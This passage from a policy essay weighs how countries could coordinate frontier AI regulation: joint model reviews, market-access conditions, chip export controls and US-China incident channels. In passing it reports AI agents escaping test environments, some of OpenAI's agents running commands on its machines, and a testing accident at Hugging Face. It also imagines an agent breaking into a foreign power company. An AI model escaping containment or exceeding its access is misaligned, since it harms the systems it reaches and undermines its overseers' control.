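The trusted regulator could fail the countries that rely on it without anyone noticing. The American regulator is the obvious candidate for the role, since most leading developers are American, but it answers to a government that wants to keep its lead in AI. It might test thoroughly for dangers to Americans and less thoroughly for harms in Kenya or Brazil, or in languages its staff cannot read. The countries relying on it could guard against this by running a few tests of their own and keeping the power to impose extra conditions, as the MHRA plans to do with foreign device approvals.

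### Joint review

Several institutes could test a model together, as medicines regulators review cancer drugs together in Project Orbis, so that nobody would gain by approving first. Countries that bear much of the harm would see the evidence before release, while the developer can still change the model.

Orbis works because each agency can refuse approval under its own law. Most AI institutes have no such power, so for now a similar arrangement would produce only joint advice. The institutes would also need access to a model at the same time. They could test it on the developer's computers, which would avoid sending copies to ten governments, but the developer could then see how they tested it.

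The main difficulty is how long reviews take. The median review in Orbis's first year took more than four months. According to the AI Security Institute, the best downloadable models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, and the gap is narrowing. A review as long as Orbis's could use up most of a developer's lead over the makers of downloadable models, unless those makers depend on copying models already on the market, in which case the review would delay them too. A workable joint review of a frontier model would probably have to take only weeks before release and continue afterwards.

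A developer could avoid the review by releasing first in a country outside it. A participating government could also use its access to learn a foreign company's secrets, which makes a joint American and Chinese review unlikely soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

### Conditions on market access

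The last design needs the least agreement. A large market, or several together, can refuse products that do not meet a standard, which raises *m* for countries with lax rules. The EU's AI Act already does this for frontier models, and Germany and France similarly got Tesla to change its product.

Regulators would need the power to inspect a foreign developer's evidence, which the EU has, and the willingness to do without the product. Britain's experience with the UKCA mark is discouraging, because few manufacturers believed the deadlines. A finance ministry may also be reluctant to cut its country's companies off from the best available model, so a country in a coordinating group could defect by granting exemptions. Developers may also respond by withholding products, as Apple and Meta have done in Europe.

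The condition works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government can stop a bank from using one but cannot easily stop a criminal. Conditions on sales also do not cover accidents during testing, such as the one at Hugging Face. Rules on how developers isolate agents during testing might have prevented more harm in 2026 than any rule about release.

Governments can also restrict access to advanced computer chips. The United States limits which chips China may buy, and in November it moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad. Bessent presented the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so the restrictions aim to preserve it. In principle, governments could use the same controls to reward safety by allowing more chips for developers that accept inspection. That offer would lose value as China learned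 to make its own chips, though Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind.

### Objections to harmonising

Harmonising rules early can make bad ones hard to change. The EU has already had to postpone its high-risk AI rules, and a treaty with dozens of members would be harder to amend. The computing thresholds in current laws may also become outdated quickly if developers learn to train strong models with less computing power.

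This is a good argument against agreeing on detailed limits now, but waiting also has drawbacks, as the UN panel warned. Governments could first agree on things that will stay useful even if the limits turn out to be wrong, such as what counts as an incident, what a safety report must contain and how to run a test. They can set a review date for anything more specific. The UN's rule for self-driving cars at first covered only slow motorway traffic, and the forum later raised the speed limit.

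Regulators can also learn what works from differences between jurisdictions. If the audits that only Illinois will require find problems that companies had missed, other states will have a reason to require them too. If the audits find nothing, the other states will have saved the expense. A single rule adopted today would prevent that comparison. But someone has to make and publish the comparison, and when the NTSB looked in 2019, nobody had properly done so for the states' rules on testing self-driving cars.

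Regulatory experiments are also fairer when the people at risk live under the government that chose them. A country that tries out lax rules for a model available worldwide exposes people in other countries to the risks. The case for letting national rules differ is therefore stronger for audits and paperwork than for safeguards against cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The third objection is that a small club does not bind outsiders. The network of institutes includes most of the rich democracies but not China, whose downloadable models are only months behind. A club that made its members' models safer would delay dangerous capabilities elsewhere by months at most. It might also deepen the division between members and outsiders. When a journalist asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small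 circles", as Zeng reported for China News Service in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

An international agreement on frontier AI does not need many members if it includes the United States and China, because those two countries have nearly all the frontier developers. Other countries could still matter as customers, and they have a stronger claim to be heard than their small share of developers suggests.

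### Why coordination may be easier than a race suggests

In the worked example, each country does better by relaxing its rules whatever the other does, so any agreement needs policing. Some useful steps do not carry this incentive to defect. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company by mistake, the United States benefits from saying so quickly, because China might otherwise take it for an attack. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the new channel to the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He thinks the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to send a warning and a common understanding of how to respond. A government might hide an embarrassing incident, but concealment is riskier if the other side can detect the intrusion itself.

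Some safety measures are also worth adopting for their domestic benefits alone. Stopping agents from escaping their test environments, for example, protects the developer's own computers, as OpenAI learned when some of its agents ran commands on its machines. Countries can adopt such measures together without verifying each other's compliance, as long as they have enough information to know what works.

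The small number of frontier AI developers also makes coordination easier. Regulators could follow a dozen or so, whereas a medicines agency has to deal with thousands of companies. Large developers prefer a single set of rules, which gives them a reason to support a common standard, though usually a lenient one.

The experts in Saeri's study apparently considered competition one of the more manageable dangers. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers or states at 16.6% if practices did not change, but at no more than 10% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. They put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities above 10% even with those precautions.

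The two governments are still competing to lead in AI. But Bessent has said that this contest will not affect the agreement on military AI, and the governments can likewise compete and still agree on who answers the phone. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Defining a reportable incident would be a much smaller request there than a common safety standard, and would show whether the channel is going to work.
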